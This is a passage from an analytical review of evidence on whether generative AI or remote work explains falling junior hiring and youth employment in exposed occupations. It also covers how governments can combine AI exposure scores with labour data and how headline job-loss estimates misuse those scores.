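Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 version of the paper, by Dominski and Lee, for a link between exposure and falling employment. That version reported the link for workers of all ages. A 10-point rise in exposure was associated with a 5.6% fall in employment when ChatGPT rated the tasks and an 8.5% fall when Claude did. Unemployment was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher. Without controls, there was almost no relationship between exposure and employment.

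For the 2026 version, Dominski and colleagues rebuilt the exposure score, extended the data to June 2026 and checked each comparison against a placebo period from the years before generative AI was in use. The earlier version also used placebo periods, but none that began during the recovery from the pandemic. Comparisons that start in late 2022 still show higher unemployment in exposed occupations, but so does a placebo comparison that starts during the recovery. The researchers now think the earlier results for unemployment and hours came at least partly from occupations recovering at different speeds. They find the decline in employment only among workers under 30.

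The 2025 version is therefore no longer good evidence of overall job losses. The revision is also a reason for caution about Kaymak's finding that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, because that comparison begins in late 2022 too.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The spread of remote work since the pandemic may have made beginners less attractive to hire. New recruits learn from the people around them and need supervision. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that software engineers who sat near their co-workers received 18.3% more feedback. If remote work slows learning and makes supervision harder, firms have more reason to recruit people who already know the job.

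As in Henseke and colleagues' British data, the exposed occupations are largely the ones that can be done remotely, which makes the effects of AI and remote work hard to separate. If remote work reduced junior hiring by 10% wherever it was common, and AI had no effect, junior hiring would still fall more in exposed occupations than in others.

| | Remote work common | Remote work rare | Average change in junior hiring |
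|---|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure | 80 occupations, down 10% | 20 occupations, no change | −8% |
| Low AI exposure | 20 occupations, down 10% | 80 occupations, no change | −2% |

A researcher who had only the exposure scores would find that junior hiring fell by six points more in exposed occupations, and might conclude that AI was responsible. But comparing occupations where remote work was similarly common would show no difference in the decline between high and low exposure.

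If only one of AI and remote work had reduced junior hiring, someone who looked only at the other would wrongly blame it. Researchers can separate the two explanations only by using the 40 occupations, a minority, that are exposed to one but not the other. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the newsletter Forked Lightning, gives lawyers and receptionists as examples. Relative to other jobs, lawyers' work is more exposed to remote working than to AI, while receptionists' work is more exposed to AI than to remote working. Junior hiring has fallen more in jobs like lawyers' than in jobs like receptionists'.

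The size of the false effect follows from a standard formula. If hiring depends on AI exposure with coefficient $a$ and on remote work with coefficient $b$, and the two have a correlation of ρ (rho), then a regression that includes only AI exposure gives:

$$\hat{a} = a + \rho\, b$$

Lambert and Schindler found a rank correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and remote work. With that correlation, and with both measures on the same standardised scale, a remote-work effect of −5 points and no AI effect would produce an apparent AI effect of about −3.9 points.

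#### What happens with both in the model

Lambert and Schindler tested this on 243 million new hires, identified from online CVs, and 407 million job adverts. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured the share of new hires who were junior and the share of adverts that asked for no more than three years' experience.

Examined separately, AI exposure and remote work looked equally harmful to junior hiring. A two-standard-deviation rise in either was associated with a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025, and around three points in the share of job adverts open to people with little experience. When both were included in the same model, the remote-work effect stayed about the same, but the AI effect shrank sharply and in many versions could not be distinguished from zero.

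In one check, dividing occupations into two groups by remote work made the AI result statistically insignificant. Lambert and Schindler also considered whether the AI scores might be a poorer measure than the remote-work scores, since a noisy measure tends to show a weaker effect when tested alongside a precise one. Their simulations suggest that the AI scores would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain the result. Finally, they found that junior hiring later fell by similar amounts in firms and regions where employers had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022.

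The timing also supports remote work as the original cause. According to Forked Lightning, junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, and by the time ChatGPT was released, the junior share of new hires was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. Even in early 2024, only 5.4% of American firms had adopted AI.

Lambert and Schindler do not claim to rule out a large effect of AI. Their data end in 2025 and measure how many juniors firms hire relative to seniors, not how many young people have jobs. If a firm hires 50 juniors and 50 seniors one year, then 50 juniors and 61 seniors the next, the junior share of hires falls from 50% to 45% even though the firm hired just as many juniors.

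### How far the AI link survives

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also allowed for remote work, with less effect on their results. They used two measures of it, one from Lambert and Schindler's own data, and report that the gap for young workers persists. It also persists when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and when they allow for how sensitive occupations are to higher interest rates.

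Dominski and colleagues used the Current Population Survey's telework questions to control for the share of people in each occupation who teleworked in 2023 and how that share had changed since. This reduced the decline among workers under 30 by about two-fifths, which would leave a decline of about 5% instead of the original 8%. The remaining decline was significant only at the 10% level. The 2025 version had used a simpler classification of which jobs people can do entirely from home, and controlling for that made almost no difference. The result therefore depends on the choice of remote-work measure as well as the choice of AI measure.

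| Study | What it measures | AI link after allowing for remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employment at ages 22 to 25 in ADP's data | Persists |
| Dominski and colleagues | Number of workers under 30 in a national survey | About three-fifths remains |
| Lambert and Schindler | Junior share of new hires and of job adverts | Shrinks sharply, often to nothing detectable |

These results conflict, but the studies don't measure quite the same thing. Hiring shares respond quickly and can fall because firms want more senior staff, while headcounts change slowly and depend on how many young people stay. CVs and job adverts are also less reliable than payroll records as evidence of employment, partly because firms may advertise jobs they have little intention of filling. Still, the disagreement fits what Henseke and colleagues found in British job adverts, where the link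 with AI disappeared or changed sign after they accounted for remote work.

Instead of relying on occupational scores, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger identified firms that had adopted AI by looking for job advertisements seeking people to integrate generative AI into the firm's work. Lambert and Schindler report that junior employment declined at those firms, and that slower hiring explained the decline. This is better evidence about AI than a correlation with exposure, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to employ fewer beginners may be more likely to adopt it.

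Forked Lightning suggests that remote work and AI have acted one after the other. An entry-level office job combines routine tasks with an apprenticeship. Remote work weakened the apprenticeship and made firms record more of their routines in shared documents, tickets and message threads, which later made the routine tasks easier to give to AI. If this is right, a regression that splits the effect between remote work and AI as separate causes is misleading, because remote work helped make AI's effect possible. The evidence for this link is thin, but a study by Gregor Schubert found that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI.

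#### Whether a widening gap points to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the gap has kept growing long after interest rates peaked, which would be odd if high rates had caused it. A similar argument could apply to remote work, which, according to Forked Lightning, still accounts for about a quarter of American workdays but is no longer spreading as it did in the pandemic.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because headcounts respond slowly to changes in recruitment. In the example of the bookkeeping clerks, the firm cut recruitment once, from ten a year to nine, and the group kept shrinking for four years. A gap that grew at a constant rate from November 2022 and reached 15% after 32 months would be about 20% after 43 months, in June 2026. The actual gap was 19%. One lasting cut in recruitment could therefore produce a pattern close to the one observed, whether remote work, interest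 rates or AI caused the cut. Such a cut could also explain the steady decline of 2% to 3% a year that Dominski and colleagues found.

Young people often change jobs, so a cut in recruitment shows up in the headcount sooner in real firms than in the example, and less of the widening should come late. If so, something may still have been reducing recruitment in 2025 and 2026.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a stronger argument by comparing employment with its level before the pandemic. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had risen and fallen relative to other work since 2018, but by November 2022 it was roughly back to its pre-pandemic level. It has since fallen below that level, so the decline can't simply be the end of a hiring boom.

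### Government records and other countries

US Census Bureau records help check whether ADP's clients are unusual. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Tucker, a researcher at the bureau, uses data linking employers with employees to study workers aged 22 to 24. The data don't record occupations in a way that allows the Stanford comparison, so the study ranks combinations of industry and state by exposure. In the most exposed fifth, young people's employment fell by an adjusted 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries.

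As in the payroll data, the main cause was a fall in hiring, which Tucker found in most sectors. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but because firms had fewer young employees. A firm with a staff of 100 that hires 20 people a year has a hiring rate of 20%. If its staff falls to 80 and it hires 16, the rate is again 20%, though four fewer people get a job there each year.

Tucker found that the drop in hires began immediately after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests a link to AI, but the drop may have come too soon to result from its use, since very few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. Employers might have held back on recruitment because they expected AI to do more later, although hiring data alone can't show their reasons. Tucker also found some signs that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and named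 remote work and rising education levels as possible explanations. Changes in monetary policy might account for up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment, but not for the sudden fall in hires.

Dominski and colleagues cite three 2026 Nordic studies of administrative records, by Kauhanen and Rouvinen, by Facius and Iacono, and by Hernæs and Kostøl, and summarise them as showing little effect on young workers. Sweden appears to be an exception. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Lodefalk and colleagues that found a decline in exposed occupations there. The generally small Nordic effects are evidence against the view that AI's abilities alone determine what happens to beginners, because the same AI products are sold in the Nordic countries and the United States. Differences in adoption, hiring practices or employment law could explain the contrast between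 the two.

#### Unemployment among graduates

Dominski and colleagues report that Fairlie and Wu found no rise in unemployment among recent college graduates in the United States through the summer of 2026. A rise might be expected if AI were shutting young graduates out of work. Fairlie and Wu's figures include people looking for a first job, which fills part of the gap left by statistics that classify the unemployed by their last occupation.

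Fairlie and Wu's result appears to conflict with Emanuel and colleagues' estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. The two findings are compatible if most of that rise came before generative AI was in wide use, and Lambert and Schindler say the rise began before then. In that case, Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against a new, AI-driven surge in graduate unemployment, but it does not show that graduates are doing as well as they did before the pandemic.

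Young people can be worse off even when unemployment is stable. A graduate who wanted an analyst's job but works in a shop counts as employed, and one who gives up looking or stays at university counts as outside the labour force. The result also gives little information about young people without degrees, who account for most of the decline that Dominski and colleagues found.

### Whether the scores forecast the decline

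The 2023 scores came before most of the decline. Young people's employment then fell in the occupations with the highest scores and grew in those lower down. For this one age group in the United States, high exposure was a useful warning of falling employment, whatever the cause. The ILO brief proposes a more limited use of exposure, as an early warning of changes in the content of work.

An occupation's exposure score is the same for everyone in it, so a software developer aged 23 has the same score as one aged 45. In the payroll data, however, employment has fallen steeply among younger developers and grown among older ones. A forecast based on exposure alone would have either missed the fall among young workers or wrongly predicted one for older workers too. To predict the difference, a forecaster would also have needed a theory of why AI or remote work harms beginners more than experienced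 staff, which the scores do not provide.

Treating exposed jobs as jobs at risk would also have greatly overstated the losses. The two most exposed groups contained about two-thirds of the jobs in the Stanford dashboard's sample, but people aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the sample's jobs in November 2022. If around 60% of these young workers were in the two most exposed groups, an 11% fall in employment among them amounts to about 0.5% of all jobs in the sample. A loss that small is hard to find in studies of the whole workforce, even though it matters a great deal to people looking for a first job.

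The correlation between AI exposure and the decline in youth hiring can be good enough for forecasting only while its cause stays in place, and researchers don't yet agree on what that cause is. Suppose a ministry uses new scores, based on AI agents, to decide which school-leavers need help in 2028. If AI caused the decline, occupations whose scores have risen since 2023 are the next places to look. If remote work caused it, the new scores may point to the wrong jobs, and a general return to the office could end the decline even while AI's abilities continued to grow.

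## How exposure measures can be used alongside employment data

The ILO brief recommends that governments read exposure scores together with labour force surveys, which show changes in employment, wages and moves between jobs, and with surveys of AI use among firms and workers. A labour ministry can use the scores to choose which occupations to examine, and the other data to find out what is happening in them. The brief doesn't explain how to combine these sources or what to do when they conflict.

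### One occupation in four situations

Suppose a country has 20,000 insurance claims clerks. Each year 3,000 leave and insurers hire 3,000 replacements, 1,000 of them under 25. The clerks' exposure would be high if they mostly read digital documents and write to customers, but low if the same job title meant spending most of the day inspecting damaged cars. Their actual use of AI could also be high or low.

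| Exposure | Adoption | What the ministry could conclude | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | AI is probably changing the work, but jobs could be growing or shrinking | Hiring of beginners falls much faster than in similar, less exposed jobs |
| High | Low | AI could change the work but mostly hasn't yet | Hiring falls even though few insurers use AI |
| Low | High | The score is out of date, or clerks use AI only for minor tasks | Hiring falls sharply, which makes the occupation a priority whatever its score |
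| Low | Low | There is no sign of a direct effect from AI | Applicants per vacancy rise and starting pay falls |

Suppose insurance clerks are highly exposed to AI and insurers have adopted it widely. If insurers cut hiring from 3,000 to 2,400 clerks a year and 3,000 still leave, the number of clerks falls by only 3% in the first year, while hiring falls by 20%. Hiring is therefore the better early signal, but the ministry also has to compare it with hiring in less exposed jobs that are just as easy to do from home. If hiring in those jobs has fallen by 18%, AI probably explains little of the drop for clerks. Data on job transitions help show how serious the problem is, because a clerk who finds similar work within a month needs less help than one who is still looking after a year.

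An early warning is most useful where exposure is high but adoption is low. The ministry could plan training and ask insurers whether they expect to adopt AI in the next six months, which American firms have predicted fairly accurately. If hiring fell while adoption stayed low, the ministry would first check for a general cause, such as higher interest rates. AI could still be involved, since insurers might be sending claims to an outside company that uses it.

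Low exposure scores and high AI adoption can occur together. Mouchel and colleagues examined 1,288 tasks for which Anthropic had recorded substantial use of Claude. They rated 12% of these tasks as unexposed on their unadjusted index and 24% on the version adjusted to Claude usage. Most of the tasks rated unexposed involve some drafting or record-keeping, but other work takes up most of the time. For example, a clerk who inspects cars all day might use AI to write up the reports. The ministry should therefore ask how many hours AI saves before deciding that the score is wrong.

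Even where AI exposure and adoption are both low, insurance clerks could still face competition from office workers who have lost jobs elsewhere. If applications rose from four to seven per vacancy while insurers kept hiring 3,000 people a year, employment figures would show no change, even though the job had become much harder to get.

The four cases can be distinguished only if the evidence of adoption is separate from the exposure score. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* warns that a measure combining theoretical exposure with records of use can't serve as independent evidence of adoption. Anthropic's measure, which incorporates the 2023 ratings, combines the two in this way. A ministry that used it to measure adoption would rarely find the third case, even if that case were common.

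### What the available data can show

Labour force surveys are usually too small to track a single occupation. If the invented country has 10 million workers and its survey reaches 50,000 of them, about 100 will be claims clerks. The estimated number of clerks would then have a margin of error of about 20%, or 4,000 people, so the survey could not detect a loss of 600. The ministry would have to track a broader group of occupations or use tax, payroll or social security records, which cover far more people.

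The United States has some of the most frequent data, but each source has gaps.

| Evidence | US source | Frequency | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, pay and job changes | Current Population Survey | Monthly | Changes in small occupations, and which jobs new entrants are seeking |
| Employment by occupation and age | Canaries Dashboard | Monthly | Employers that don't use ADP |
| Job losses | California's tracker of benefit claims | Monthly data | Other states, and people who can't find a first job |
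| Firms' use of AI | Census Bureau business survey | Every two weeks | Which workers use AI, and for how many hours |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Canaries Dashboard in June as one of three AI Economic Indicators. The other two are the Adoption Monitor, which uses surveys and international data to track AI use by firms and workers, and the Takeoff Tracker, which monitors signs that advances in AI are transforming the economy (MeriTalk, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Launches AI Economic Indicators Platform*). Together, the three come close to the combination the ILO recommends, though their update schedules differ.

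ADP's records are also less reliable for some kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their estimates differ from national surveys mainly in education, health care and public administration. A ministry should therefore be wary of using the dashboard to judge what is happening to teachers, nurses or civil servants. The researchers' pay data also leave out bonuses and company shares, so a cut in either would not show up.

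#### Outside the United States

European governments have comparable sources to draw on, but these are slower. The EU's labour force survey is quarterly. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms about their technology once a year and leaves out those with fewer than ten workers. Nordic countries can detect much smaller effects by linking surveys to administrative records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark.

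Poorer countries have much less data. According to the ILO brief, only a few countries, including the United States, Italy and Germany, have detailed information on the tasks in each job and update it regularly. Employment data can also be old. The ILO's figures for Laos, for example, are from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so they can't show any effect of generative AI.

The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a review by an EU agency that works with countries outside the Union, found it difficult to identify a clear and direct relationship between occupations' exposure and their employment growth. In poorer countries, adding a few questions to an existing labour force survey may be more useful than creating a new exposure index. The questions could cover whether people use a computer at work, whether they use AI, and for which tasks. Newer answers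 would also improve on the old survey data that Gmyrek and colleagues had to use to adjust exposure scores for these countries.

### Exposure counts reported as job losses

In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate committee for health, education, labour and pensions estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Their report, the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), explains the method:

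1. The staff took 15,638 task descriptions from O\*NET, covering 774 occupations.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, how far AI, robots and other machines could automate each task in the next ten years.
3. They averaged the answers for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplementary ones.
4. They converted the average into a percentage of employees displaced and multiplied it by the number of people in the occupation.

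The fourth step turns an exposure score into a forecast of job losses, and the staff don't explain how. An occupation in which AI can do three-quarters of the work would lose three-quarters of its jobs only if every employer adopted the technology, demand didn't grow and no new tasks appeared. For bookkeeping clerks, the method gives a loss of 76%, or about 1.26 million jobs, which is roughly fifteen times the loss that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for 2025 to 2035.

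The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and describe the result as one possible future, in which companies automate aggressively. Yet their tables label the figures as ChatGPT's prediction of job losses. The Axios headline *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) kept the number and the word "could" but omitted that the number came from a chatbot's ratings of tasks.

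The following month, a Fortune magazine headline went further, saying that AI can already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce. The article, *MIT report* (Smith, 2025), covered the Iceberg Index, a measure from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that estimates the share of *wages* paid for skills AI can technically perform. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers who each earn $50,000, for a total of $5 billion. A score of 12% means that AI's abilities overlap with skills worth $600 million of those wages, not that AI can replace 12,000 people.

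MIT's *The Iceberg Index*, a page of answers to common questions, says that, contrary to the headline, the index does not estimate job losses. It also says that the index leaves out economic incentives, whereas Smith writes that the research covers work AI can do at a competitive cost. The index's own documentation is the better guide on that point. Smith later explains that the figure does not predict layoffs and that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah are using the index to plan for changes in their workforces. MIT recommends this kind of planning, provided that the states combine the index with other labour and economic data.

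### What anyone publishing a score should report

Scores can also lose their caveats as they pass from one study to another. Lund and colleagues traced how later work uses the 2023 scores and found a gap between research and policy. Studies that ask which workers AI will harm, and when, still rely on those scores, while newer methods that might answer the question better circulate mainly among researchers. Cohere (2026) says in a post accompanying the paper that the scores have reached Senate proposals.

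Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their ratings in 2023, including doubts about whether a list of tasks can fully describe a job. Lund and colleagues argue that these limits compound when others reuse the scores. For example, Serôdio used these early ratings of American tasks as one of four exposure measures in a study of British jobs, pay and hours. He also had to match American occupations to British ones.

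Lund and colleagues try to measure how outdated the scores are by comparing GPT-4 with the best models of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. The index rose by 26%, but the percentage has no clear meaning because the index has an arbitrary zero point. Their stronger evidence comes from the replication by Yin and colleagues, in which raters disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work. The scores are therefore least dependable for the jobs where a ministry would find them most useful, since it can guess the exposure of a roofer or a typist without a score.

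Mouchel and colleagues suggest that anyone who publishes an index for policy use should state the choices behind it, give the main results under plausible alternatives, let readers inspect individual ratings and make the index easy to update. Henseke and colleagues already follow Yin's advice to give results from several raters. They report, for instance, that their index has an average correlation of 0.80 with the Felten scores, ranging from 0.76 to 0.83 depending on the model. Publishers can also easily date their scores, as *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* does by stating that its ratings apply to AI systems of late 2025 and early 2026.

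Publishers should also separate missing ratings from zeros. In the comparison by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, three models each failed to score between 4 and 58 of nearly 18,000 tasks. The researchers left these tasks out of the averages because counting them as zeros would have understated the exposure of some occupations.

For the unadjusted index by Mouchel and colleagues, a headcount that met these standards might read: "Seven AI models, using 2026 instructions, put 39 million US workers in exposed occupations, based on 2021 employment. The total ranges from 14 million to 49 million, depending on how we count tasks that need extra software." Readers could still misunderstand it, but they would find it harder to treat 39 million as a precise count of jobs at risk.

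New ratings can greatly change an occupation's position. Court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to 0.21 in the adjusted index by Mouchel and colleagues, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. These changes don't measure AI's progress, because the instructions and raters also changed. To make later comparisons cleaner, the researchers designed their index to produce dated releases and keep the old ones. A model rates a task again only if the most relevant news and research passages have changed. Even then, a score could rise because journalists have written more about AI in that occupation.

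None of these practices can show that the ratings are right. Mouchel and colleagues have no outside human check on their ratings. They propose having people with experience of the occupations label a random sample of disputed tasks.

### Acting before the employment data arrive

Employment data show losses only after they have begun, so a government that waits for clear evidence may act too late. Brynjolfsson made this argument when the Stanford lab launched its indicators, saying governments and businesses are "flying blind" and can't safely rely on lagging indicators. For example, by the time the Stanford researchers first reported the gap in young people's employment, in August 2025, it had been growing for more than two years.

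The delay could be longer still for a ministry that has to set up a programme. Suppose hiring of claims clerks falls by 600 a year. The ministry takes 18 months to confirm the fall and a year to fund a retraining course, and the first students need another year to finish. By then, insurers have hired 2,100 fewer clerks than they otherwise would have. Brynjolfsson proposes to remedy the delay with faster data rather than forecasts from exposure scores. Monthly payroll records could shorten the time needed to confirm the fall, but not the time needed to fund and complete the course.

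Whether to act early depends on the cost of being wrong. If a measure costs $C$ and brings a benefit $B$ only if jobs disappear, it is worth taking when the probability of losses, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

With invented figures for the claims clerks:

| Measure | Cost | Benefit if jobs disappear | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add questions on AI to a labour force survey | 0.2 million | 10 million | 2% |
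| Design a retraining course, without opening it | 1 million | 20 million | 5% |
| Retrain all 20,000 clerks | 100 million | 150 million | 67% |

An exposure score doesn't give the probability of job losses, $p$. A high score may justify thinking that the risk is above 2% or 5%, but not that losses are more likely than not. The ministry could therefore collect better data and prepare the course based on exposure scores alone, then wait for evidence from hiring before retraining everyone.

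Some policies are useful even if AI destroys no jobs. Lund and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who call these "no regret" policies and include early-warning systems and stronger worker protections among them. The Senate staff's report proposes requiring companies to say when layoffs are due to automation. This partly qualifies, because it would produce useful information even if the estimate of 97 million is far too high. But companies might misreport the cause, and the rule would miss jobs that disappear because firms stop hiring.

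Lund and colleagues also recommend agreeing in advance which changes in the data would trigger a particular response. The ministry could, for example, open its retraining course if hiring of claims clerks under 25 fell by 15% relative to similar jobs for two quarters in a row. Insurers normally hire about 250 of these clerks a quarter, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 6%, so a 5% trigger would produce many false alarms.

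Exposure is also a poor guide to who needs help most. Manning and colleagues, whose work Lund and colleagues describe, combined exposure with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and ability to move. Highly exposed workers were on average better able to adapt, although some groups and regions had high exposure and few resources. Allocating training money by exposure alone would therefore send much of it to people who could manage without it.

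Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurements, but accepts that they can help target government support until better data exist. Yin, in IZA World of Labor, warns governments not to set training priorities from one model's estimate. A ministry shouldn't use the scores by themselves to announce how many jobs will be lost, close a training course or tell school-leavers to avoid an occupation. Low scores also give it no basis for withdrawing support from an occupation. Mouchel and colleagues think the greatest danger is treating an index as a forecast of displacement and using it to justify decisions about individual workers. A claims clerk's score describes the average content of a job title, so an insurer choosing whom to dismiss can't learn from it what a particular clerk does.
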